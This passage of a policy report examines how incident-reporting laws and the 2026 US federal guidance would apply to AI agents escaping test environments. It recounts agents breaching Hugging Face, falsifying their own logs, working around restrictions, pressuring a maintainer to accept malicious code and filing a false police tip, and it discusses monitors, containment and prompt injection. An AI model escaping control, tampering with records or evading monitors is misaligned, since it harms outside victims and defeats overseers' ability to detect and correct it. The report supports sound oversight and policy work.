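This threshold is much lower than 50 casualties or a billion dollars, and the third item could cover some privacy violations that cause no physical harm. The threshold still depends on an incident's outcome, and the Hugging Face breach does not clearly meet it. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but its servers are not obviously critical infrastructure, and it recovered.

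The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, gives more precise deadlines. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, it should send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

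The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case most naturally. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. But the code's main example of such a breach is the theft or escape of a model's own weights, so the deadline may not cover a model attacking someone else. The research model raises a further difficulty because OpenAI never intended to release it, and the Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has a clearer legal connection, even though it did less of the damage.

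OpenAI's notice brought the incident to a regulator's attention, which is more than happened under California's law. It is less clear whether the company thought the notice was required or sent it as a precaution. GovAI points out that European rules did not then require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can ask for documents and arrange its own evaluation of a model, but receiving a notice does not oblige it to do either. Under the Act's original timetable, the Office's powers to enforce these duties began only on 2 August 2026, after the breach.

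### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report once they determine that a safety incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in July. Counted from 20 July, its deadline would have been 23 July, the earliest of these dates:

| Rule | Time allowed | Date if it had covered the breach |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 23 July |
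| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days from learning of the model's involvement | 25 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before all three. A shorter deadline therefore helps little in a case like this unless the law also covers the event. Snow described the New York and Illinois laws as very similar to SB 53, which suggests that New York might have received a report of the breach no sooner than California did. But Illinois's SB 315 is also the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor who visits regularly could notice repeated warnings that never amount to a reportable incident.

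### GovAI's diagnosis

In GovAI's brief, Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so he concludes that these laws must have important gaps. He identifies two: the laws do not reliably uncover incidents, and they do not ensure that anyone else learns from them.

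His first two recommendations are to make near misses reportable and to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These would have made the most difference before the breach. A government that received a report after 27 June would have had two weeks to ask why the run was continuing. It might not have asked, and a brief notice about agents misusing a package store might have looked unimportant to an official. But the 5 July report would have been harder to overlook, since by then agents had taken over part of the company's test infrastructure.

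Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research have shown that outside groups can do useful work on a case like this within weeks, but they depended on OpenAI for access and accepted its restrictions. An investigator with a legal mandate could have started in May and asked why the June run continued.

Two further proposals about evidence would require developers to make it easier to tell whose agent did something and to preserve specified data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and confirming where the attack came from took four more days and an exchange about stolen credentials. Better identification would shorten that interval, though agents that can forge credentials might also be able to remove whatever identifies them. The case for preserving data is stronger, because the agents falsified logs and investigators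 had to work through an enormous number of actions.

The brief also recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Finally, developers would have to plan fixes for the failures, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. The safe harbour is the hardest part to get right. If OpenAI had received broad immunity in return for its August report, California might have found it harder to hold the company responsible for ignoring the earlier warnings. A narrower rule could prevent the report itself from being used against the company while leaving the underlying conduct open to legal action.

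### The case for a narrow threshold

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limited scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This position is reasonable because the office has to review every critical incident report that developers file, and its staff also deal with wildfires and attacks on water systems. Requiring a formal notice for every failed attempt to reach the internet from a test environment would add to their work.

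The number of incidents supports this concern. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleged that the company had told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Still, a duty to report every occasion would have produced dozens of notices from one company, many of them probably about events that had no effect outside it.

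Another argument for a narrow law is that a broader one may not pass. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed. Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. US Representative Ro Khanna does not regret opposing SB 1047 and argues that regulation belongs at the federal level.

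Newsom's office responded to the breach by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. The law's annual review, however, covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would therefore have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

A threshold between these extremes could require a developer to report whenever its model gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whatever the damage. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, without requiring a report of every internal test failure. It would have missed the warnings of May and June, at least those confined to OpenAI's own network, so an authority would still need some way to learn about near misses. A simpler or voluntary report might be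 enough for those.

OpenAI has asked for something similar. In August it called on California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it described as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, and the quoted wording does not explicitly require developers to report what they find. Still, OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, conceded the main point about scope by asking the state to cover incidents inside its own test environment.

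### What voluntary disclosure added

Officials read California's law as requiring no incident report. Even on a broader reading, OpenAI could have satisfied it with a confidential form by 4 August, and the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised summary. Instead, the public got a statement within a day and two long reports within six weeks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told Snow at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would provide.

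The clearest benefit of OpenAI's announcement was the review that followed at Anthropic, which checked about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the OpenAI incident prompted the review. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. A confidential report to California officials would not have prompted the review unless they had passed the warning on.

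JFrog also benefited, because OpenAI worked with it to reproduce the flaws the agents had discovered and check the repairs. This work protects other companies that use Artifactory. Hugging Face could confirm that it was no longer looking for an unknown attacker.

But OpenAI decided how much to disclose. According to California's complaint, the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit, about a third of the number it had given investigators. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to an incident it had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can comply with that rule by saying nothing.

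The lawsuit may affect how much companies volunteer next time. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim depends on whether the breach was reportable under SB 53. He argues that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, which the company had described at length in its own August report. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that it was open about the problem and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major developer faces. Lawyers for OpenAI and its competitors may now advise shorter reports. But the lawsuit also made public the fuller count of more than 80 incidents, which OpenAI had given to investigators while choosing not to publish most of the cases itself.

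## The White House accord and the demand for immediate disclosure

The US government first obtained a promise to share safety information on 21 July 2023, three years before the Hugging Face breach. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated. They agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for this purpose, and four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

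The companies did not agree on a deadline, on an agency to receive the information, or on how serious a risk had to be before they shared it. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than those on the market at the time. The promise to share with rivals led to the agreement that the Forum's members signed 20 months later. Each developer still had to arrange its own channels for sharing with governments, with no common rule about what to send.

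### The four controls

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was working on its own plan for the most powerful models. In June the president had ordered a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version of the plan that officials showed companies in early August had no process for publicly reporting incidents. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory.

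On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. It fits on one page, plus signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

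1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
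3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

All reports in this scheme end up with the company's own board. None of the passages quoted in The Western Journal or in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* commits a company to tell the government, another developer or an affected party about an incident. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists no such duty either. The closest provision is a general statement that companies should have processes to ensure that issues are "promptly identified and resolved", which a company could do without telling anyone.

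The external auditor is the most likely source of outside pressure. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. An auditor's independence and thoroughness will therefore depend largely on the company that hires it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could agree on a reporting standard at those meetings, although they have not promised to.

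The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The accord includes xAI, which the Forum's information-sharing agreement does not cover. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have joined both the accord and the agreement.

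### The visa applications and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 28 September, the day before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord. It is not clear whether he knew about it at the time. Around then the company also found the 20 incomplete visa applications. The two cases became public together on 9 October, but their dates differ:

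| | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Detection | Late September | 28 September |
| Notice to the affected agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Notice to the White House | 9 October | By 9 October |
| Publication | 9 October | 9 October |

The State Department heard about the August applications 38 to 68 days after the model submitted them, depending on the exact dates, and about the one in May after at least 130 days. As in Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, but it then took at least eight days to tell the department. Anthropic may have spent that time looking for similar cases and working out what had happened, but neither task obviously prevented it from sending the police a two-line warning on 28 September.

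The visa applications came from an unreleased research model that sometimes accidentally closed the practice form, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The visa application form is open to the public, and a State Department official told Axios that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

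The Philadelphia tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which the company had asked to invent example tasks for web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area", though the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

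Anthropic disclosed these cases in a longer report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes models that ran commands on someone else's server through a software flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish its task. This could help explain why the visa case was detected slowly, because a model that submits a public form may look to software that monitors for hacking as if it has completed its work normally.

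Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September, and says they had minimal real-world effect. Federal officials described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" is hard to justify on the published facts. Anthropic believes from the transcript that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. But the police could not have known that from the tip. If the spam filter had missed it, a detective might have spent hours looking for a suspect the model had made up.

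Anthropic did not name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police had already identified themselves in a press release that morning, and a State Department official confirmed the visa applications to Axios. Confidentiality makes sense for an organisation whose server still has an exploitable flaw, but it is harder to defend when a public form worked as designed. The public would have learned much less if the police and the State Department had also kept quiet.

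Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip and added another check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains its models. These are sensible fixes, and other developers could copy them from the report, which would not have been possible after a private call to the White House.

### "Not optional"

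The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. On 9 October the Force gave Axios a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The officials wrote, "This notification and remediation process is not optional," and called it a critical national security obligation.

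They demanded that Anthropic give "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" and immediately help the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. They also demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, repair any damage, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place to stop the same failures from happening again. The Force added that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

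The demand goes further than the accord the companies had signed ten days earlier, but a compliance officer would have trouble turning it into a procedure. The Force did not define an incident. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" would include every scam email a customer wrote with a chatbot. The Force also did not say which companies the demand covered, beyond calling them "SI companies", or which office should receive the reports. "Immediately" could mean after the event, after someone at the company notices it, or after the company understands what happened. In the Hugging Face case, those dates were weeks apart.

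The demand for full public transparency also conflicts with the interests of some victims. An organisation that asked Anthropic not to name it presumably does not want the Force to insist on publication. A workable rule would need to treat prompt private notice to the victim separately from a public account, which might have to wait for repairs.

The Force also referred to "a memorandum of understanding" that the president had secured with the leading AI companies, and said it expected them to "honor their obligations". This may refer to the accord, but the accord's published terms do not contain the disclosure obligation. If the Force meant another document, it did not identify it. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement also left unclear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

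Clayton's later comments suggest that the demand was not yet a settled rule. On 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements for developers, according to MeriTalk. Such requirements were therefore unlikely to have been in effect eight days earlier.

### Michael's reporting process

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day period for advising the president. The recommendations should therefore be due around 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks that covers "model control and accountability", among other subjects. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

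Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is building the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would cover much more than the laws in California and Europe do, because a jailbreak is a flaw that may not have harmed anyone. It also overlaps with what the Forum's members already tell one another. A company that now shares a jailbreak with five rivals might also have to report it to Michael, and could become more cautious about recording what it finds.

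Clayton wants the process to be timely and comprehensive, so that companies and agencies can identify possible harm and coordinate their responses. He has also said that the government needs candid conversations with companies, without delaying their work. These aims may conflict. Clayton told the same interviewer that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", a role that may discourage candor because companies are rarely open with law enforcement about their own mistakes.

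Kupor has suggested a way to depend less on companies' candour. In a television interview on 12 October, he discussed independent auditors who would report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The arrangement would build on the accord's third and fourth controls. If officials could read the auditors' reports, they might learn about incidents that a company had recorded but never disclosed, though not about those that the company and its auditor had both missed.

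By 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, a Trump administration spokesperson told Reuters, whose story CNA published as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In the remarks Reuters reported, the spokesperson did not specify what would trigger a report, when it would be due or who would receive it. The voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in October is more specific, but it did not come from the Force.

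### What could make disclosure compulsory

As of September, Congress had passed no law on how companies should report incidents, what counts as one, or who should investigate, according to Axios. State laws would not have helped with the October cases either, since nobody died and the damage was trivial.

A president may be able to compel some reports without new legislation. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to send the government the results of their safety tests. Critics doubted that the Act gave him that power, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order covered test results rather than incidents, but it was in writing and relied on a statute, whereas the Force's statement cites no written order or statute.

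Kupor has pointed to existing criminal and civil law. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety*, he describes working with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the article, product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Anti-hacking law usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so it is hard to apply to an agent that broke into a system without instructions. Clayton takes a simpler view: "If your product does that, you are responsible." That may become the law on damages, but a company could be fully liable for a break-in and still have no legal duty to report it.

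Consumer protection law looks more promising, since the FTC could act against a company that advertised the accord's controls but did not have them. But the published terms contain no promise to report incidents, so a company would not break them by staying silent. Anthropic is more exposed because it has said publicly that it plans to disclose further unintended behaviour. Enforcement based on promises therefore falls hardest on the companies that promise the most, and gives the others a reason to promise less. Securities law is similarly limited, because it punishes misleading statements to investors, and many incidents would be too small for an investor to care about.

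Export controls are the most forceful option the officials have mentioned. In The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate With Government*, Michael threatens to use them, among other executive powers, against companies that do not cooperate. The threat is credible because the government had already imposed export controls after the reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, and losing foreign customers could cost a developer far more than a fine. But officials are unlikely to restrict a company's exports for taking nine days to report a spam message, so the threat would do little to improve the reporting of small incidents. For large ones it could backfire, since a company that expects to lose foreign sales if it reports frankly has a strong reason to interpret the evidence narrowly.

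The government could also write reporting duties into its contracts. The Defense Department already requires many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. A similar clause for AI agents would have a clear legal basis, a deadline and a penalty, and the government could adopt it without waiting for Congress. The clause would apply only to companies that sell to the government, and perhaps only to the products they sell, so it might not cover a research model that stays inside the laboratory. The Force's statement did not mention contracts, though they seem the quickest way to give its demand some legal effect.

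The remaining incentive is reputation, which probably gives the demand most of its force today. No developer wants the Director of National Intelligence to accuse it of failing to take responsibility, especially while the government is deciding how to regulate the industry. But reputation is a weak incentive to disclose incidents that nobody else knows about. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed agent break-outs weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

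### Flexibility and enforcement

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this loose for now. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he accepts that it leaves questions open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

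The recent incidents give this argument some support. California's legislature carefully defined a critical safety incident, but within a year state officials concluded that the definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach. A legislator drafting a threshold in 2025 probably would not have foreseen a model that applies for visas because its practice form failed to load. The Force could respond within a day because it had no threshold to check. It could also ask for things that reporting laws often leave out, such as help for the people affected.

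Critics see the accord's same loose terms as a way to avoid regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters much the same, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. On this view, the October demand is sternly worded, but disclosure still depends on what companies decide to reveal.

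The way the demand came about supports the critics. The Force learned about the visa applications from Anthropic, then publicly rebuked the company. A developer that had found something similar and kept quiet faced no rebuke. Without a penalty for silence, the next company in that position may decide that saying nothing is safer.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough indication of how other companies responded. The state alleged that, more than five weeks after the Force told every company to disclose incidents immediately, OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it had described to investigators. OpenAI may have told the Force about more cases privately. But the Force had made no exception for incidents with no effect outside the company, and there is no public sign that it objected to the gap.

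Flexibility is much more useful in deciding what to report than in setting deadlines and recipients, because nobody can yet list every way an agent might misbehave. The Force could name one office to receive reports, require a short first notice within a few days of discovery, and keep the definition of an incident broad. Companies would then know what "immediately" meant, and officials could tell when a company had failed to comply.

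### The November proposal on liability

A month after its warning, the Force turned to incentives. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months, with a possible extension. The officials thought the standards agencies use to decide whether to act against a company after a cyber incident might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this account in Arabic from an unnamed administration official who spoke to Bloomberg.

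The accounts differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg reported that the aim is to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The spokesperson quoted by Reuters described options to help providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The officials may have discussed both, but the two policies are very different. A bank that reports an attack by an AI agent is usually the victim, while an AI company that reports the same attack may have caused it. Limiting the AI company's liability could therefore leave the bank with less help from regulators.

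Neither account cites a published text, and a recommendation does not bind the agencies until they act on it. If they adopted it, a company might avoid investigations or penalties from the federal agencies that took part. But federal agencies cannot waive the claims of a state or a private plaintiff, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. Philadelphia could still seek compensation if a false tip had wasted its detectives' time. It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover such an event, since the model sent a form through a public website and did not breach the police department's security.

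The most important missing detail is whether agencies would protect only a company's report or also excuse the conduct it describes. The accounts also do not mention a requirement to report promptly. Without one, a company that waited five months could receive the same protection as one that called the victim the same day.

The 12-month period is also a problem because the government usually has several years to bring a case. A company that reports an incident in October 2027 would want to know whether its protection lasts into the following year. Its lawyers are unlikely to recommend a candid report if that protection might expire a few weeks later.

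Limited protection could still be worthwhile if it brought in reports that the government would not otherwise receive. The officials had a plausible reason to try it. The earlier threats came with no reporting system, and only days after the accord the FTC had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety. Ferguson, who runs the FTC, attended the November meeting. Developers would learn more from a public commitment by his agency about how it would treat a company that reported promptly than from either the October warning or the anonymous account of the liability proposal.

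## What counts as reportable under the October 2026 federal guidance

The Super Intelligence Force demanded on 9 October that companies disclose incidents, but did not define "incident". NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition a week later in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, for dealing with AI agents that act outside their limits. Members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

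The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face under very similar conditions.

### What makes an event a control incident

A control incident happens when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge.

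The agencies define an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on its own towards a goal. It usually consists of a model and scaffolding, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser. It can also contain several smaller agents that work together. A chatbot that can only produce text is not an agent under this definition, so it cannot cause a control incident, even if it gives someone dangerous medical advice. The definition sets no minimum capability. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the Philadelphia tip, would qualify, although it may not be the highly capable kind of agent the agencies mainly wrote about.

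The agencies do not define "significant". They say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. They leave a common severity score to future work and say that, for now, each company should choose its own criteria in advance. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still classify the same event differently.

Some cases are easy to classify. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that none of the runs caused harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched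 off some safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary products. But it is hard to see how a company could call the attempt to insert malicious code insignificant.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The operator has nearly always given the agent some instruction, so investigators have to decide whether that instruction covered the action. According to Eurasia Review, an agent may have permission to use a tool without authority for everything the tool can do. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

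The definition is less clear about ordinary customers, who are neither operators nor adversaries. If a customer asks an airline's AI booking agent for a refund above the airline's limit and the agent pays it, the action was uninstructed on a literal reading, even though the customer asked for it. An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions outside "the user's intent", which would exclude this case if the customer counts as the user.

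The action must also compromise a limit, but the limit can be implicit. If an operator lets an agent delete old files and it deletes some that the operator still needs, the agent may have made a mistake within its permissions. But the operator could argue that it had implicitly forbidden the agent to delete anything important. If implicit limits are read that broadly, almost any serious mistake becomes a control incident. The agencies reduce the problem by advising operators to give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and restrictions. Clearer instructions might have settled whether the Philadelphia tip broke a limit.

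An incident can be reportable even if it affects nobody outside the company. This is the biggest difference from the laws in California and Europe, which depend mostly on harm. For example, some of OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident when they got online in May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The NSA's press release also confuses this point by referring to actions "with real-world impacts". A company that read nothing else might conclude that events inside its own test environment do not count. The definition that all three agencies signed is the better guide, and it explicitly includes such events.

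### Near misses and outside attackers

A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of one. This could include a mistake made before the agent has done anything, such as an engineer giving a group of test agents the wrong network permissions, even if a colleague corrects them before the test starts. The risk must be of losing control, but not necessarily of harm, so an agent that almost gets past its monitor has had a near miss even if it could not have damaged anything afterwards.

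Whether an event is reportable depends largely on what a company ought to foresee. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to design their security assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On that assumption, almost every configuration error in a test environment creates a foreseeable risk. The agencies probably do not want a report about each one, and they ask companies to score the severity of near misses as well as incidents. Companies can use those scores to leave out trivial cases, but they can also set the threshold high enough to avoid inconvenient reports.

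Hoefer argues that near misses are useful because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident can't. Collected reports could also show which safeguards tend to catch the problem. This works only if companies report similar events in similar ways, so the lack of a severity score is a serious gap.

The agencies do not regard an agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident if an attacker instructed them. This excludes a large group of events. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them. The agencies take the same view of a model with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone has planted deliberately.

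The exclusion follows from the purpose of the new term. A control incident is one where the AI system is the source, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. Officials previously concentrated on AI systems as targets. SecurityWeek describes an earlier CISA exercise on AI incidents, in which more than 50 experts considered threats to an AI system, to other systems it had created or enabled, and to the information stored on them. That definition would not have covered an agent that broke into a stranger's server. The new term covers such cases, and existing security guidance still covers the attacker.

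The two kinds of event also need different responses. After a prompt injection, a company would want to find the attacker, block the page and warn others who use similar agents. If an agent crossed a boundary by itself, the company would look at the model's training, the wording of the task and why containment failed. Counting the two together would make it harder to tell whether models were getting better or worse at staying within their limits.

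Control and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. OpenAI's agents caused a control incident when they left their test environment and a cybersecurity incident when they entered Hugging Face's servers. Other control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without authorisation.

The exclusion will be difficult to apply in the first hours after an event, when nobody knows the cause. Conventional monitoring may not detect prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises a workshop that NIST held in May. A company that finds no hidden instructions therefore cannot be sure there were none. It may also prefer to blame an attacker rather than its own model.

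Some events will have two causes. For example, an attacker might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might then switch off a monitor on its own initiative to finish the job. The agencies exclude injected instructions only when they are the "primary cause", which seems to allow reporting the agent's disabling of the monitor as a control incident.

In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. The criticism is fair from the perspective of a business that uses agents and must deal with both kinds of failure. It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, because a term that covered every harmful action by an agent would not help anyone find the cause.

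### Evidence and the decision to restart

Most of what the agencies ask for happens before anyone files a report. According to National Law Review's summary, a company should keep whatever it needs to investigate, including the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in its training, the test environment and the network logs. It should also record actions the agent attempted but the software rejected. These can show what the agent was trying to do when a log of its successful actions would not.

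The logs need time stamps and protection against tampering, and the agent should not be able to access them. Tampering is a realistic concern, since agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their own records. The logs should be detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the agent's steps, the tools it used and the reasoning it wrote down. Good records matter more here than with most software because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov notes, and investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident.

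People should then verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a closely related model might make the same mistakes or miss the same evidence as the one under investigation. The investigators should also find out whether similar agents took part or got past the same controls.

According to Hoefer, the agencies also want a root-cause analysis. For the visa applications, that would mean asking why the agent could reach the live government website and why nobody noticed the first application before the model sent the rest.

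The Mitiga executive points to a weakness in the evidence. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network, but their list omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses in other systems. The services that receive an agent's requests keep their own logs, which the agent usually cannot alter, so a company that suspects its agent of faking records would be wise to ask for those logs.

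While the investigation continues, the company should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they obtained. Isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can work through several connected services. In June, OpenAI's on-call team instead advised that the suspicious test run could continue.

Before restarting the agents, the company should:

- rebuild the model, its software and its settings from versions it has verified;
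- repair or report any vulnerabilities the agents exploited;
- check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work;
- confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' steps;
- document its decision and the remaining risk, and prepare an after-action report.

Senior leaders should allow work to resume only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI could hardly have met this condition when it resumed its cyber tests in July, two days after the alert about Artifactory. Replaying the agents' steps might have shown its leaders that the agents were communicating.

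Incidents during training need extra care because the model may learn from what happened. If an agent cheats and receives a high score, training on that episode could encourage it to cheat again. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches could also teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask companies to recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

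### Where the reports go

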